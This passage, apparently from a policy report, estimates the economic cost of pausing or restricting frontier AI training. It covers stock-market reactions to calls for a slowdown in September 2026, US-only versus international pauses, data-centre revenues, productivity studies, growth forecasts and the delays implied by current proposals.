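The losses for the last four rows build up over two years or more. The loss from giving the government power to block training is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how investors expect the government to use that power. A company that couldn't predict whether it would get permission for its next training run might find it harder to borrow, even if the government never blocked a run.

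An open-ended halt could also do more damage than spending levelling off without a market collapse. If companies kept new plans at a quarter of their former pace, spending would fall well below its present level by the end of the decade. The 0.25% is best read as the loss over the first two years.

### How investors reacted to the calls for a slowdown

Share prices fell in response to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, which gives some evidence of how investors might treat a restriction. He published it on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon backed him. On the following Monday, Nvidia closed down 3.3%, and the memory and storage companies Micron and Sandisk fell by about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The falls were larger in Asia, where SoftBank, a major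 investor in OpenAI, lost 10% and the South Korean chip maker SK Hynix lost more than 6%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell only 0.48%. If the roughly $40 trillion of shares that households own fell by the same percentage, households lost about $190 billion. If they spend 3 cents less per year for each dollar lost, annual consumption would fall by about $6 billion, or 0.02% of GDP.

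Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, some of the biggest buyers of chips, rose that morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg they rose because the big cloud companies could stop adding data centres if AI progress slowed, and keep earning money from the ones they had. Amazon's cash flow surged in the same way when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic.

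If Luria is right, share prices are less likely to collapse but investment is more likely to fall, because the cloud companies would raise their cash flow by cutting spending on construction and equipment. A restriction could therefore bring about the investment part of Furman's reversal without most of the loss of household wealth. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected a smaller fall in spending. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. That could happen if the two companies slowed down voluntarily, but not under a rule that covered every developer.

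One day's prices are weak evidence. Oil and bond yields were rising at the same time, and investors expected the Fed to raise rates that week. Luria doubted that a slowdown was happening, since no company had announced a halt to training. Suppose investors had raised the odds they gave to a lasting halt by five percentage points, and this explained the whole 0.48% fall. Certainty of a halt would then imply a fall of almost 10%, reducing household wealth by around $4 trillion. If households cut spending by 1 to 3 cents per dollar of lost wealth, consumption would fall by 0.1% to 0.4% of GDP. If the odds had risen by only one point, the implied market fall would be almost 50%. Nobody knows how much the odds changed, so the September figures can't show how the market would respond to a binding rule.

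### US-only and international restrictions

A restriction that applied only in the United States would leave foreign developers free to catch up and take customers from American ones. In his essay, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. That result depends heavily on the paper's settings, in which a rival that starts six months behind catches up in 12.

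After the first year or so, a US-only pause could therefore start to reduce American companies' sales of AI services. Losing $1 of those sales would usually reduce GDP by more than losing $1 of server purchases, because most of the work behind the services takes place in the United States. American data centres could keep their equipment in use by running freely downloadable Chinese models instead, but American developers would lose their share of the revenue. If the rule applied to training on US soil rather than to American companies, some of those companies might also build their next data centres abroad.

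These risks are why many supporters of a pause want other countries to join. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would support a pause only if leading developers in several countries agreed to "stop under the same conditions", according to Fortune (2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the United States could begin a short pause alone, because most frontier development happens there, but that a long halt would need worldwide enforcement.

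An international halt would stop customers from moving to foreign rivals, but it would reduce foreign demand for American-designed chips. US exports of technology products were running at about $17 billion a month in 2026, a rate equal to 0.6% of GDP. Only some of these exports are for AI, and many contain foreign parts, so the loss would be a small part of that 0.6%.

How much any national or international pause would subtract from growth also depends on whether companies keep buying chips during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that compute keeps growing during a pause, which lets a developer catch up afterwards. This kind of pause would reduce GDP the least, because investment would continue. But the paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that a large stock of unused compute could allow extremely fast progress once an agreement ended. Governments that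 wanted to prevent this would have to limit chip purchases as well as training, which would reduce investment.

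## Effects on later output and productivity

Data centres can keep adding to GDP growth after investment in them stops rising, because they go on producing services. Suppose companies install 100 server racks every year and each rack runs for five years. From the second year on, investment is constant and contributes nothing to growth. But the number of racks in use rises from 100 in the first year to 500 in the fifth, and sales of their services can grow with it. After that, new racks only replace old ones. So if a training restriction held investment at its present level, growth from AI services could continue for several years.

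Carpinelli and colleagues use the accounts to trace two ways these services affect GDP. One is sales to final users, such as households with a ChatGPT subscription and foreign companies that use American data centres.

The other channel is productivity gains at businesses that use AI to make something else. Their payments for AI are an intermediate cost, so GDP rises only if they produce more, or if AI frees workers and materials that are then used to produce something elsewhere.

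### Sales of AI services

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate the first channel from the cost and rental price of one Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs:

| Per rack | $ million |
|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.0 |
| Land, building, power, cooling and other costs | 1.5 |
| Yearly rent at the prices cloud companies listed in October 2025 | 6.6 to 10.1 |
| Yearly running costs | 0.2 |

Even at the lowest of these rents, a rack in constant use pays back the $4.5 million in about eight months. The paper estimates a payback period of around a year, which allows for idle time, failed chips and discounts on long contracts. At that rate, new data centres would earn about as much each year as they cost to build, so their services could soon add an amount to GDP comparable to the investment.

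The calculation assumes that data centres run at full capacity, that prices hold up and that most of the services go to final users. Evidence from 2026 supports the first two assumptions, as chip rents rose and Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity. The third is weaker, because Carpinelli and colleagues had no data on who buys the services and inferred that most buyers were final users from the small number of ordinary businesses that used AI. As AI companies sell more to businesses, a larger share of their revenue becomes a cost to another business rather than a sale to a final user.

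In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised sales of about $108 billion, or 0.33% of US GDP, up from about $19 billion a year earlier. The $108 billion is only a quarter of the above-trend spending on data centres in Furman's simulation, but about the same as the American-made part of that spending. Judging by these revenues, AI services seem comparable in size to the investment after subtracting imports, but not before. This is only a rough check, because the $108 billion leaves out sellers such as Google and includes sales abroad and to American businesses.

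Most of these sales would continue under a training restriction, because customers pay to use finished models. Research at frontier developers uses about 27% of AI compute, so nearly three-quarters would remain in use even if the research chips sat idle. The remaining chips could also serve more customers over time. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Stopping all frontier research would slow those gains, but capping the largest training runs would probably leave many of them intact.

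GDP overstates what the country earns from data centre services because it counts the rent without deducting the wear on the servers, many of which are imported. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore expect the effect on net income to be much smaller than the effect on GDP. Companies would still have good reason to replace old servers during a restriction as long as the rents covered the cost.

### Productivity so far

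The second channel is harder to find in the data. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour, equipment and other inputs don't explain, so it rises when firms get more from the same inputs.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that the bank found gains of around 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship across the economy. Both findings can be true if those uses make up a small share of all work. Work that becomes 30% more productive takes 23% less time. If AI did this for 5% of all hours worked, the economy would save about 1.2% of its labour, or less than a quarter of a percentage point a year over five years. The gain in output can be smaller still because, as Soto and colleagues point out, faster coding does little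 for a company's output if another stage of the work is the bottleneck.

Carollo and colleagues, who also found only small aggregate effects, report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so they could easily have missed changes in the second half of the year. They think large and lasting gains are likely because AI is spreading widely, is leading to related inventions, and is still improving quickly.

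If AI were already raising productivity substantially, productivity should be growing faster in industries that do a lot of office work than in others. Soto and colleagues compare three groups of industries by their exposure to AI. The most exposed group, which covers information, finance, and professional and business services, has faster productivity growth, but it also did before, and none of the groups shows a clear break from its earlier trend.

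The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) is more encouraging. Since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. But the sector includes data hosting and software publishing, so it produces AI as well as using it. A data centre with billions of dollars of servers and few employees has very high output per hour worked, whether or not its customers become more productive.

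Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, tried to separate the effect of AI from other trends. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how much two groups changed:

1. Rank 19 sectors by the share of firms that used AI in 2022, according to Census Bureau surveys.
2. Treat the top quarter as AI-intensive. These sectors were information, real estate and rental, professional services, company management and education.
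3. For 61 private industries within the sectors, compare productivity growth in 2022–23 with growth from 1998 to 2021.
4. Subtract the change in the other industries from the change in the AI-intensive ones.

The regression is:

Growth = industry effect + year effect + β × (AI-intensive industry after 2021) + error

The industry effect allows for industries that always grow faster, and the year effect for booms and recessions that affect everyone equally. β is the extra growth associated with heavy use of AI. The average growth rates in the paper are enough to reproduce it:

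| Average yearly growth | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7% | 2.0% | +1.3 points |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.9 point |
| **TFP, difference (β)** | | | **+2.1 points** |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 point |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 points |
| **Labour productivity, difference (β)** | | | **+1.3 points** |

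The TFP result is statistically significant at the 1% level and the labour productivity result only at the 10% level. But labour productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew hardly any faster than before. Nearly all of their advantage arose because labour productivity stopped growing in the other industries. The method assumes that, without AI, the AI-intensive industries would have slowed as much as the others. That is doubtful so soon after the pandemic, which affected restaurants and airlines very differently from software companies.

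The effect on TFP also looks too large for AI to have caused. A sector could reach the top quarter with only about 7% of its firms using AI, and firms that had only tested it counted as users. ChatGPT didn't launch until late 2022. If AI users produced a quarter of the group's output, their TFP growth would have had to rise by more than eight percentage points a year to explain the result.

When Highfill and Samuels instead ranked the sectors by their use of AI in 2018, the estimates fell to 0.9 points for TFP and 0.55 points for labour productivity, and neither was statistically significant. They call their results preliminary. Their study is stronger evidence that differences between industries changed after 2021 than that AI caused the change.

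In both versions of the study, AI-intensive industries relied less on additional labour for their growth than other industries did, but their total output did not grow significantly faster. This kind of productivity gain adds to GDP only when the workers an industry no longer needs find productive work elsewhere.

### What a restriction would delay

Small effects so far don't rule out large ones later. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the productivity gains from computers were missing, and Highfill and Samuels note that economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed substantially to growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but how much it adds to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level. Businesses have taken a long time to adapt to similar technologies in the past.

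Much of that adaptation could go ahead without better models. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives expected larger gains to come, although the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived. During a restriction, a company that has only given its staff a chatbot could still reorganise its work around existing models, but it would have to wait for any gains that depend on models not yet trained.

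The cost of waiting is roughly:

Loss of GDP = yearly gain from better models × length of the delay

Suppose better models would add 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, on top of the gains from wider use of existing ones. A one-year delay would leave GDP about 0.5% lower, or $165 billion a year in a $33 trillion economy. How long the loss lasts depends on what happens afterwards. The table shows how much better models would have added to the level of GDP by the end of each year:

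| Year | No delay | One-year delay, then the same pace | One-year delay, then a faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

If progress resumes at its old pace, growth returns to normal in the second year, but GDP stays 0.5% lower for as long as better models would have kept adding to it. The total loss over four years is 2% of a year's GDP, or $660 billion. In the last column, developers catch up by the third year, perhaps because they kept buying chips during the delay, and the total loss is about $250 billion.

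The 0.5% is about twice the short-run loss if the buildout levels off, so under long restrictions the lost productivity gains could matter more than the lost investment. Under the same assumption, a ten-year halt would leave GDP about 5% lower. But the example assumes that businesses would have put each new model to use quickly. If they were still several years behind in using the old ones, a delay in training would reduce GDP by less. It would reduce GDP by more if better models were easier to adopt, for example because they needed less supervision.

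### Low and high forecasts

The 0.5 points is only an illustration, and published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast is among the lowest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports it as about 0.07 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Potlogea and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, report his estimate for GDP as less than 2% over ten years and compare it with forecasts that the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year.

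Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, cover much of this range with one model. They vary how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it and how much it improves each task. By 2030, GDP is 1.6% higher than without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15% a year by then. They describe the modest result as slightly above Acemoglu's. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

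The next table applies the formula to each forecast, with a small correction for compounding at high growth rates. It assumes that growth without AI would be 2% a year. For the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, it uses the gap between the 2.5% growth they expect overall and the 3.5% they expect if AI progress is rapid.

| Forecast | Addition to yearly growth | GDP lost from a one-year delay | In today's economy |
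|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's TFP estimate, in Karger and colleagues | 0.07 point | 0.07% | $23 billion |
| Acemoglu's GDP estimate, in Potlogea and Ho | Less than 0.2 point | Less than 0.2% | Less than $66 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Less than 0.5 point | Less than 0.5% | Less than $165 billion |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, rapid progress | 1 point | 1% | $330 billion |
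| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | About 2 points | 2% | $660 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, in 2030 | 13 points | 11% | $3.7 trillion |

All of these rows except the survey overstate the loss because they treat the whole gain from AI as a gain from better models. The error is probably greatest for Acemoglu, whose estimate starts from the tasks that AI could already affect. Acemoglu argues that most of these tasks are worth little or that AI can't yet do them reliably. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the estimate is a poor guide to the value of future ones. But anyone who accepts his low forecast should also expect a delay to reduce output very little.

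The extreme scenario depends far more on new models. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes it as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems", meaning AI that helps build better AI. The proposed speed limit would slow that process. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy with autonomous AI agents to one where AI remains a tool. Growth with agents is faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). A long restriction that kept AI at the level of a tool could therefore forgo a very large amount of output. However, RAND's result assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the transition has no major costs.

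GDP omits the harms that a restriction is meant to prevent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites two of these harms, loss of control over AI and its misuse for bioterrorism, as reasons to slow down.

Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore not settle how much output a delay would lose. Two economists could agree on how long a rule would delay such AI and still differ tenfold in their estimates of the lost output.

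### How long the current proposals would delay AI

Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining would delay progress by much less than six weeks, because other research continues. In December 2026, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably slightly too low. If all useful capabilities were also three days late, the loss in the 0.5-point example would be about 0.004% of GDP, or $1.4 billion.

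The estimate does not measure effects on GDP, and AI can become commercially useful well before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic's next model might still reach customers six weeks late. If every developer's models were six weeks late, the loss in the same example would be about 0.06% of GDP. If only one company delayed, many customers could use a competitor's model in the meantime.

Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay progress by more than the wait itself. Lifland's modelling suggests that AI would automate nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, by about four months. The delay is this short because researchers would keep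 working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

If AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, a five-month delay would lower GDP by about 0.2%. But AI that could do nearly all white-collar work might add much more. At the 15% growth rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would leave GDP 3% to 5% lower until the economy caught up. Companies could still sell each new model during the delay, so most of this loss would come years later, because the model's successors would arrive later.
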